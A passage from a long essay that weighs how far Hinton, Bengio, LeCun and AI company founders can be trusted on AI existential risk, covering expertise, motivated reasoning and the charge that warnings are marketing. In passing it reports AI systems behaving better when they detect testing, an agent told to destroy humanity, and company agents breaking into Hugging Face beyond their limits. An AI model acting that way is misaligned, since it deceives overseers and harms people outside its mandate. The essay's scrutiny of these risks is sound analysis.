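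Alignment researchers do get feedback, since they can test whether a model deceives them. But feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. If Bengio is correct that AI systems already behave better when they detect that they are being tested, researchers who run many successful tests may become more confident without getting better at judging whether a system is safe.

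Experts can still forecast something nobody has seen if they have an explicit theory of it. Astronomers can predict a future eclipse because they understand how the Earth and Moon move. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system far more capable than its makers would behave.

### Are Hinton and Bengio trespassing?

Many critics suspect AI researchers of epistemic trespassing when they judge the dangers of AI. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) defines a trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. Its leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud.

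Trespassing is hardest to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, which need evidence or techniques from several fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, a question that takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers to answer. Another is how large the existential risk from AI is. By Ballantyne's standard, Hinton trespasses when he gives a confident estimate of that risk, and so does anyone else with expertise in only one of the relevant fields. LeCun also trespasses when he assures people that they will stay in control.

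One of the three defences Ballantyne considers for a trespasser is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. Tetlock's findings give Hinton some support here, because political scientists have not shown that they can make accurate long-range forecasts. But they do know a good deal about how governments have handled dangerous technologies, and Ballantyne warns that outsiders easily underrate fields they don't work in. Another defence is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter. That can't be true of deep learning, since three people who shared its highest prize have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

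An expert's skills can carry over to another field, but they transfer less well as the situations grow less alike. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adapted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that adding was the kind of thing you did in problems like this. Understanding how governments behave is very different from understanding how neural networks behave, so Ballantyne would want to see a record of good judgement in the new field before accepting that an AI researcher's skills carry over.

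He doesn't want experts to confine themselves to their own fields, since he thinks most important questions require trespassing. Experts can learn the second field, limit themselves to questions within their own, or make conditional claims. Hinton would have better grounds for saying that people will probably lose control if companies build superintelligence with today's methods than for telling Congress that it has about a year to act. Experts can also work with people from the other fields. Bengio did something like this with the roughly hundred contributors to the *International AI Safety Report*, so his current judgement deserves more attention than the figure of around 20% that he gave in 2023, before the work began.

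In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that experts who trespass on other fields have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they think trespassers must also know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously. Hinton passes this test in one respect, because he lowered his public estimate of existential risk a long way out of regard for colleagues. He does worse on consciousness, because he continues to voice his suspicion that today's AI is conscious even though very few cognitive scientists share it, as Philip Ball notes in Prospect (October 2026). The case for existential risk doesn't need that claim, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without any experience. But Hinton's willingness to keep making it is a reason for listeners to check which of his opinions fall within his field.

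### The pioneers against other sources

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, began with a friend of the writer's. The friend had been unconvinced about AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023, and the writer wanted to know whether he had been right to change his mind so much on one man's word.

The pioneers each have thirty to forty years of experience, which is a reason to listen to them, but that alone puts them level with other deep learning experts and behind the people who build the newest models. By the writer's count, they had produced only one big paper between them in the previous five years. They stand out because they were right when most of their profession was wrong. They chose neural networks when the dominant approach was to program computers with symbols and explicit rules, and they persisted from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the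 field produced very little. For the same reason, the writer would discount AI researchers whose own methods never got as far, such as Judea Pearl, who is worried about the risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not.

The writer then gives the pioneers somewhat less credit, because they were drawn to neural networks by their resemblance to the brain. The networks probably work because they can represent rich patterns, not because of that resemblance, and backpropagation has little in common with how brains learn. A commenter replies that the pioneers imitated the brain because it was so capable, and they did end up with capable networks, so their reasoning can't have been all that bad.

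A more serious problem is that LeCun made the same bet. The bet raises the standing of all three men equally, so it gives a listener no reason to prefer Hinton and Bengio to LeCun on the question that divides them. Listeners also need to allow for a selection effect, because in any field some of the many researchers with unfashionable ideas will turn out to be right, and those are the ones who become famous.

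Like nearly everyone else, the pioneers failed to predict how fast AI would advance in the years before the essay. The writer takes this as a reason to trust them less, and every other source less too. Physicists could predict what an atomic bomb would do, and climatologists can forecast how quickly the Earth will warm, but nobody has comparable expertise about the future of AI. The essay concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most sources on AI risk, and that any individual expert deserves less weight on this subject than on most others. The friend had therefore changed his mind too much, though understandably, because a scientist as eminent as Hinton in a more mature field would have deserved that much trust.

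### Critics of the experts

Others would give the estimates no weight at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have only personal judgement to rely on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but an AI catastrophe offers neither a good set of past cases nor a purely physical system to calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge behind the forecasters' judgement that would oblige a government to listen. In their subtitle, they call the process speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They admit that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act, but they reply that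 governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time worrying about an alien invasion. They repeated their argument in September 2026, when Hubinger's figure was in the news.

If they are right, a well-informed and unbiased assessor might refuse to name a probability. The risk claim would then be false, but that wouldn't show that the danger was small. A government can't refuse in the same way, because if it lets companies carry on, it is treating the risk as tolerable even if no official has estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good across a wide range of possible risks. That is sensible where such policies exist, but a government can't use this advice to decide whether to accept a costly restriction that would be worthwhile only if the risk were high.

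Writing in *Prospect*, Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked what qualified Coxon and Hubinger to predict the end of humanity. He said most assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that the press is credulous towards people from the industry, whether they are excited or terrified, while it ignores outside critics or labels them sceptics. She wants many more kinds of expertise in the discussion.

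She is right that some of the relevant experts are missing. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and policy at University College London and is much better placed than Hinton to say how regulation works in practice. Ball also points out that people who build AI have a poor record of understanding minds. Some of the field's founders thought chess was a good test of human-like intelligence and expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades. The computer that finally beat the world champion in 1997 was built for chess and won by sheer calculation.

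But the danger could be real even if journalists listen to too few kinds of expert. Ball himself says that critics should object more to how the warnings are framed than to their numbers. Stilgoe fears that lawmakers will write rules for "a future fantasy" and neglect the power that technology companies already have. They could neglect that power even if the risk is 10%, and calling the danger a fantasy assumes that it isn't real, which is the point in dispute.

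### The critics lack feedback too

Nobody has been able to watch many civilisations build superintelligence and see how many survive. Hinton therefore lacks the practice he would need to judge the danger well, and so does anyone who calls it negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that policies to restrict AI development are likely to increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so any general doubt about whether people can make such forecasts reliably applies to theirs too.

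The objection therefore weakens the testimony on both sides. The listener in the earlier example gave the risk claim a 30% chance, which rose to about 46% when Hinton turned and would have fallen to about 24% after hearing from a comparable scientist who stayed calm. Suppose this listener reads Kahneman and Klein and decides that such scientists are only slightly more likely to turn if the claim is true (25%) than if it is false (20%). Hinton's turn then raises the 30% only to about 35%, and a colleague's calm lowers it only to about 29%.

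A listener who discounts the experts in this way stays close to their original estimate of the risk, so someone who started at 3% will remain unworried and someone who started at 60% will remain frightened. Neither can cite the experts' lack of skill as a reason for the other to move. Doubting an estimate is also not a reason to think the risk is lower. If Hinton's 10 to 20% is little better than a guess, the right figure could be 1% or 50%.

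Each side still knows more than the other about some questions. People who train neural networks have had decades of feedback on what the networks can learn, usually much more than a linguist or policy scholar who tells them that progress is about to stop. The policy scholar is better trained to judge whether a government will act in time, though Tetlock's results suggest that this training may not help much.

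## What changed the pioneers' minds?

ChatGPT's explanation of a joke was one of the things that unsettled Hinton. After Fox News asked him for an interview, he drafted rude one-line replies for fun and settled on "Fox News is an oxy moron". He asked ChatGPT to explain it. It first said that he was calling Fox News fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished, according to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a profile for *The New Yorker*.

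Anyone with an internet connection could have run the same test. Hinton's work at the time led him to draw a larger conclusion from it than most people would have.

### Two kinds of computer

A digital computer keeps what a neural network has learned separate from the hardware. The network's weights are numbers in a file, and the network will behave the same way on any suitable chip that loads the file. Chips need a lot of electricity to be that exact. In his last years at Google, Hinton wanted to build each weight into the hardware instead, by setting how easily current flows through a component. In a later part of the profile, which the writing coach Chip Scanlan republished with annotations, Hinton says he hoped to cut a system's power use from a megawatt to thirty watts.

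This brain-like, or analog, design has two drawbacks, which brains share. One is that it needs a learning procedure other than backpropagation, which traces errors back through an exact record of a network's calculation. No two analog chips are quite alike, and nobody has an exact description of any of them, so no such record is available. According to Hinton's summary of a Cambridge lecture in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), backpropagation copes with large networks much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. Hinton and his co-authors had already conceded in their 1986 paper that backpropagation wasn't a plausible account of how brains learn.

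The other drawback is that the knowledge is lost when the chip fails. A new chip can acquire it only by learning to imitate the old one's answers. Hinton had devised a good way for one network to teach another, called distillation, in which the teaching network passes on a probability for every plausible answer as well as the right one. He compares it to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian but in some ways looks like a Raphael, which is more useful than the name alone. Even with distillation, he thinks, learning from a teacher is slow and painful.

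Digital copies can skip it. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, imagines thousands of identical agents, each studying a different dataset. Every copy starts with the same weights and works out how its own data should change them. The copies then pool the results:

new weights = old weights + average of the changes that all the copies worked out

This is possible because the copies are identical. The millionth weight does the same job in each of them, so a change from training one copy on chemistry papers can be averaged with a change from training another on French novels. Two people's brains are wired differently, so nobody can average what they have learned in this way. If Hinton wants to share the quantum mechanics he has learned, he has to explain it in sentences.

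In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio gives the speed of speech as 39 bits a second. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, fills 16 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at that rate would take about 13,000 years, while a fast data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second would carry them in under three minutes. This comparison overstates the computers' advantage, since many of those bits are redundant and a sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject, but even a large correction would leave most of the gap.

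### Hinton's epiphany

Engineers had known for decades that they could copy a network, but this began to worry Hinton once the networks were good enough to be worth copying. He told the journalist Scott Pelley, in an interview that Digital Scholarship excerpted, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any person. He has also claimed that they know a thousand times as much, which would mean they hold about 100,000 times as much per connection. He inferred that backpropagation might be a better way of getting knowledge into a network than whatever the brain does.

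Hinton said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views. He explained why at an MIT panel in October 2023, transcribed by the university's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). While thinking about analog computing that spring, he had "an epiphany" that digital intelligence was probably just a better form of intelligence, one that could never have evolved because it uses so much energy. He stopped believing, as he had for fifty years, that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better. He concluded that AI might soon be much more intelligent than people.

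The comparison per connection is the weakest part of this argument. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, or one second for every 40,000 connections in the brain, so a brain has little need to pack its knowledge tightly. A language model has to fit much of the internet into far fewer connections, so its density may reflect its task rather than a better way of learning. Brains also do much more than store facts. LeCun pointed out to Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice.

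Critics often say that brains learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. Hinton replied on the panel that they were comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. He said the difference shrinks a lot when the undergraduate and a fully trained language model try the same new task. That is a fair answer about new tasks, but the model was trained on vastly more text than any undergraduate has read.

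Hinton didn't want this conclusion, which counts in his favour. He had hoped that the brain learned by something like the Boltzmann machine, a network he co-invented in the 1980s. "If I was God, I'd make it true," he told Rothman. He gave up that idea for backpropagation, which he found intellectually unsatisfying, only because it worked better. Wishful thinking therefore probably doesn't explain his view of how machines learn, though his view of what they might do to people needs separate support.

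### Bengio's timetable

Bengio had encountered the argument for worrying about AI four years earlier, in 2019, when he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of AI systems whose goals differ from what people intend. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually, but he didn't change course. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and he expected society to enjoy large benefits long before then. He also expected human-level AI to work so differently from the neural networks of the time that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

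When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how seldom it failed. He had expected human-level AI to take a long time, partly because neural networks lacked what psychologists call system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. His papers argued that the networks were missing some ingredients for it, and he had been working for over two years on a new method to supply them. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, and Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only trained it with more computing power or on more or better data. If scale could close part of the gap and new methods such as his might close the rest, human-level AI could arrive soon. He revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

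Bengio hasn't always stated the estimate in the same way. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the same range of 5 to 20 years, but with 95% confidence and for superhuman AI. It would be odd for him to be surer about the harder milestone, so the percentages are probably rough. The shared range makes more sense, because he thinks the easier milestone would lead quickly to the harder one. He relies on Hinton's argument about digital copies for that step, and he credits the Cambridge lecture.

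During the same winter and spring, he began to read more about AI safety. He became convinced that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that he and his colleagues were racing to build one anyway.

### New evidence and an old argument

Hinton and Bengio had new evidence about what AI could do, and therefore about how soon it might overtake people, but neither had made a comparable discovery about controlling it. Hinton's main worry is that an AI system with almost any goal will achieve it more easily with more control, so it may try to get more. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published a version of that argument in 2008, and Bengio had read about the problem of misaligned goals in Russell's book.

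Bengio's FAQ includes a formula that makes it easy to see how much the timetable alone can do. He asks readers for four probabilities, assuming that governments make no relevant changes to regulation. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, P(B) is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and P(C) the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defences then protect us. The risk is roughly

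P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The square brackets give the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose a reader puts B at 20%, C at 40% and D at 70%. If this reader raises A from 10% to 60% after using GPT-4, the total goes from under 2% to about 9%, although they have learned nothing about whether AI can be controlled. (Bengio counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, so the result is not an estimate of existential risk.)

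The formula covers only ten years, however, while the claim about existential risk has no deadline. Someone who was sure in 2019 that superhuman AI would arrive in 2080 already had reason to consider its risks. Moving the date to 2035 raises their estimate of existential risk mainly if it leaves too little time to prepare. Bengio thinks it does, because societies and governments adapt slowly. But AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, which gives researchers realistic systems to practise on, something he thought they lacked in 2019.

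Anyone who uses current AI systems every day has already seen much of what changed the pioneers' minds. Bengio adds a sense of how surprising the progress was, because he had a detailed theory of what neural networks lacked and watched them improve without it. He also knew of research, including his own, that might close the remaining gap. Hinton adds his judgement, after years of work on alternatives, that nothing suited to brain-like hardware comes close to backpropagation.

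Bengio's view on control is the opinion of an able newcomer who looked for a solution and didn't find one. He writes that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry", which makes it less likely that he overlooked good news. But he can report only that nobody had a solution in 2023, which is compatible with LeCun's prediction that one will be fairly easy to find. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* quotes Hinton as saying that people may manage to keep smarter systems benevolent, "But maybe not."

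Bengio's revised range for human-level AI, counted from 2023, runs from 2028 to 2043, so as of late 2026 it hasn't been tested. In 2023 he pointed to ChaosGPT, a chatbot-based agent that somebody had jokingly told to destroy humanity. It was too incompetent to do harm, and Bengio asked what such agents might manage in five or ten years. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fits his revised timetable better than his old one, though those agents aren't human-level AI.

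Hinton's account of pooled learning still describes how developers train large models across many chips. It applies less well to finished products, since a chatbot doesn't normally change its weights while talking to millions of people. His claim that "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, is therefore too strong. It also remains unproven that brains have the worse learning method.

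The control premise has held up best. Altman and Hubinger, who work for competing companies, both said in 2026 that the problem remained unsolved. The breach also showed that a developer's agents can do serious damage outside their intended limits, though it didn't show that people would lose control permanently.

### "Looking the other way"

Bengio's timetable explains why he became alarmed in 2023, but he thinks it only partly explains why he was calm before. In his essay he says he was "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. He had built his career and identity on the belief that his research was good for people, and he found it painful to consider that it might be destructive. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when what a person wants to be true affects which evidence they look for and how hard they question it.

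If he is right about himself, his earlier calm was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. In the earlier example, the scientists had a 60% chance of staying calm if the risk claim was true and an 80% chance if it was false. If half of them never really look at the question and so stay calm either way, those chances rise to 80% and 90%. Hearing that one of them is calm should then lower a listener's probability that the claim is true from 30% to about 28%, instead of to 24%.

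The chances that one of them turns also halve, from 40% and 20% to 20% and 10%, but the likelihood ratio is still 2. So if researchers tend to look away from the danger, their calm is weaker evidence but their alarm is as strong as before, provided the tendency is equally common whether or not the danger is real.

Bengio's account may overstate how blind he was, since converts tend to describe their former selves that way. He also had an honest reason for calm in 2019, because the systems in his laboratory were incompetent and most of his field shared his view of the timetable. That part of his old opinion was a judgement about evidence that turned out to be mistaken.

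Some of his change may have been in feeling rather than belief. He writes that his grandson, then 20 months old, is constantly in his thoughts. Joep Meindertsma, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes something similar in a published conversation with Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for seven years without being afraid. After seeing GPT-4, he pictured how things might go wrong in his own life, and he cried often for about two months. He had already accepted the argument, so his distress is little evidence of whether it is sound.

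Bengio may also have changed his idea of what caution requires. He cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who put the probability at 10%, thought caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and preparing for it. A scientist can move from Fermi's attitude to Szilard's without changing their estimate of the probability.

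### Guilt, reputation and heroes

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and people still repeat this as his own description. Bengio denies saying this to the BBC or anyone else. He told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially those who had built their careers on doing something useful. He says he was asking himself whether his research still matched his values. The headline makes that sound like a breakdown, which gives people an unfair reason to distrust his judgement.

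Reports of Hinton's guilt are inconsistent. *Time* wrote that he had left Google partly to speak about his regrets, and he told the *Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't. But when people ask whether he regrets his work, he says no, and he sent one journalist a link to Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". Either way, guilt can hardly have convinced him that AI is dangerous, because scientists feel guilty about creating something dangerous only after concluding that it is. Before that, the prospect of guilt gives them a reason to avoid the conclusion, as Bengio says he did.

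Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, called Hinton's warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour" in a May 2023 interview with *Fast Company*. She was disappointed that he hadn't stood up for Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's work on AI ethics and had taken real risks much earlier in their careers to oppose what the company was doing. Marx (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, likewise finds Hinton's outlook unhelpful for dealing with harms such as those to workers.

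Someone who rejects Hinton's argument on these grounds commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is weak evidence for a chemical structure, but other chemists could test the ring, and it was right. Similarly, identical networks can pool their weight changes whatever Hinton's reasons for saying so.

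The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is the evidence. If Hinton had a motive to give the same warning even if the danger were small, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. Suppose there was a 10% chance that he would have turned to public warnings for the sake of his reputation, whatever the truth, and that otherwise the earlier figures of 40% and 20% apply. The chances of his turning become 46% and 28%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6. A listener who began at 30% now ends at about 41% instead of 46%. Whittaker's charge justifies a reduction of that sort, and a larger one for a listener who finds it more plausible.

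It isn't very plausible as a full explanation. In early 2023 Hinton was one of the most honoured computer scientists alive, and he had little public disgrace to redeem. His age and wealth made it easier for him to speak, but they do less to explain his opinion. He told The Spectator (*'We may be history'*, 2023) that he hadn't slept properly for months, which suggests that he was sincere, though sincere people can be wrong. Bengio changed his mind in the same months, at 59, with a laboratory to run and no imminent retirement. Whittaker's argument about Hinton's priorities is stronger. Hinton's silence over Gebru and Mitchell is a reason to doubt that he was watching closely for every harm his field might cause, but it has little bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

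Kyunghyun Cho criticizes the audience more than the scientists. Cho, a professor at New York University who worked on attention with Bengio, told VentureBeat in June 2023 that he respected both Hinton and Bengio. He warned against glorifying "hero scientists" and treating any one person's warnings as gospel. Scientists may also be drawn to the role, since it is flattering to be the creator who returns to save everyone from his creation. That is one more motive to weigh, but listeners can answer most of Cho's objection by no longer treating Hinton as a hero.

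### The calm colleagues

People who worry about AI also often explain their opponents' calm in psychological terms. Hinton suspects much scepticism about AI comes from an unjustified faith that humans are special. Igor Ivanov, the psychotherapist, thinks people deny the risk in large part because they believe what they want to believe. His mother told him she wanted him to be wrong.

These explanations deserve the same treatment as Whittaker's. They can't show that LeCun's arguments are bad, but they make his calm weaker evidence of safety to the extent that he would have stayed calm even if the danger were real. In 2023 he ran AI research at Meta, and like Bengio he had spent his career on work he believed was good for people, so he had both money and self-respect at stake. Calm from a researcher with neither at stake would be stronger evidence. Outsiders can't tell how much these motives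 affect LeCun, just as they can't tell how much Hinton cares about his reputation.

The psychological explanation can be applied so freely that it fits whatever a scientist does. If we always read alarm as courage and calm as denial, every reaction supports the risk claim, so none of them can be evidence for it. Meindertsma and Ivanov recognize this danger, and admit that worried people also have delusions and unhealthy ways of coping, and that such problems are easier to spot in the other camp. Bengio likewise includes himself when he asks people with strong positions to examine the emotions behind them. It is more useful to ask each scientist what they would have to see to change their mind. By 2023 Bengio had seen systems do things that his theory implied they couldn't do yet, and he gave up his timetable.

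## Are founders' warnings marketing?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price, Amodei and his six co-founders owned stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had published an essay warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Critics suspected that warnings like his were helping to sell the shares.

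The founders have so much money at stake that skeptics were right to ask whether their warnings are marketing. But people who call the warnings marketing may be accusing the founders of advertising, of distracting the public, or of trying to shut out rivals, and the evidence for each accusation is different.

### Advertising, distraction and capture

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued in Fortune six weeks before the listing that the warnings work as advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) says that AI companies need investors and customers to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that a technology thought capable of ending civilisation will also seem capable of routine work such as answering emails. He thinks a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker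 intends it. The investor Michael Burry calls the warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*.

Marketing explains warnings about AI's power better than warnings about losing control of it. Customers want an assistant that is capable and does as it is told. Hubinger was describing a defect when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. A company interested only in advertising would say that AI is immensely powerful and safe in its own hands. Amodei sometimes comes fairly close to that, as when he writes that developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small.

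Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, for example to workers and artists. Amodei's September essay does mention cyberattacks and serious economic disruption alongside loss of control, though a company can easily mention a harm. In June 2026, The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* compared his proposals with the climate promises of oil companies. Before the Paris talks in 2015, Shell, Saudi Aramco and others announced their support for a global climate agreement. Many oil companies backed a worldwide carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, and they kept lobbying against rules they disliked. This is a good reason to distrust a company's preferred remedy, but it gives us little reason to doubt the danger, because the climate was warming whatever the oil companies' motives were.

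Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. In 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring in strict rules and shut down competition, VentureBeat reported. He particularly feared that such rules would harm open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

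David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, renewed the charge in September 2026. Amodei had just proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let in outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Sacks called this a cartel and said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall adds that a large company can easily afford the fixed cost of an audit, which is too expensive for a start-up.

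Some of Amodei's proposals since then don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he outlined in November would apply only to the companies building the most capable models, and would let regulators block their training runs as well as their releases. The Townhall column had criticized his September essay for ignoring legal liability, which would cost Anthropic money. In November he wrote that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. But exempting start-ups would not help Meta, whose open models are most at risk, according to the column.

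Anthropic had also been showing Congress its own draft bill, which leaked in October. It was weaker than a similar bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to thezvi in the newsletter *AI #191*. Anthropic would have little reason to propose weaker rules if it mainly wanted to burden its rivals, but good reason if it wanted to look responsible while keeping its own burden light. So the leak is a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic, but it doesn't quite fit Ng's theory.

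### Alexander's reply

On 15 October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered all three charges on Astral Codex Ten. He called them clearly false, arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the founders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

For outside expert opinion, Alexander cites Hinton, Bengio and a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics. He writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until May 2023, and Alexander mentions his resignation in the same paragraph. He also writes that Bengio said he "regretted his life's work", which looks like a version of the BBC headline that Bengio disowns. Hinton left Google before he began campaigning, so the mistake about him doesn't support the charge that the warnings are marketing. But Bengio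 is the better example of an expert with no product to promote.

Bengio's alarm is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't make the founders' own statements more reliable. Someone who trusts Bengio because he has no product to sell can listen to him and ignore Amodei.

Alexander's claim about the founders' earlier warnings is only partly right, and holds up best for Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He asked governments to regulate it, and said that ideal rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Altman had no AI company to protect when he wrote this, which weakens the case for reading the second half of that sentence as an early sign of regulatory capture. Musk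 said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon", called AI "our biggest existential threat", and was inclined to favour some regulation. He later agreed to give $10 million to AI safety research.

The evidence for Amodei's early views is a conversation on 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He and three others met Yudkowsky to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked on making future AI safe. Amodei discussed the danger as one of the sceptics. Yudkowsky described an AI that was told to maximise the number of smiling faces, so it filled the universe with tiny ones instead of making people happy. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, found this class of failure "implausible", according to a summary that all the participants approved before MIRI (2014) published it.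 They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI built to answer questions.

Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), gives the same impression. In the 2013 conversation, Amodei points out that nobody can see exactly what a perceptual system is doing internally, but doubts that an AI built with such methods would necessarily be dangerous. He did not warn then, as he did thirteen years later, about AI whose developers can't fully understand or control it.

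By 2017, when he was working on safety as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was much closer to his present position. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that year that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate as more of them joined in, and cooperation between companies is also the second step in his 2026 plan. His record shows a sceptic who became worried before he had a company to promote. That is arguably better evidence than Alexander's version, in which he was worried all along.

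### Sincere, but still biased

These records make it hard to believe that the founders invented their fears to sell shares in 2026, but they don't establish how reliable the founders are now. Hardly anyone starts a company to build human-level AI without believing that such AI is possible and will be enormously powerful. People who found the idea far-fetched in 2015 mostly went into other work. Founders would therefore agree about the power of AI even if they were all wrong, so their agreement on that point is barely evidence for it (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Alexander also picked three founders who had given warnings, and a random choice would have weakened his case.

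A sincere person can also let self-interest affect which part of the truth they emphasise. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right, but Anthropic launched its first product that year, and a pause would have been very inconvenient for it. By the time he thought pacing was necessary, Anthropic was one of the leaders.

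The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that Anthropic filed draft papers for its listing in early June 2026, at about the time Amodei published an essay on AI policy and the company released a new model. In September, his call for a slowdown came within days of Coxon's resignation, and Altman and Musk endorsed it within a day. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger found that suspiciously convenient, though he didn't go as far as calling it staged. But Anthropic releases models so often that almost any essay it publishes will be close to a release. Amodei also said he spoke up in September because AI progress had accelerated since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The timing of the break-in did not depend on when Anthropic chose to list its shares.

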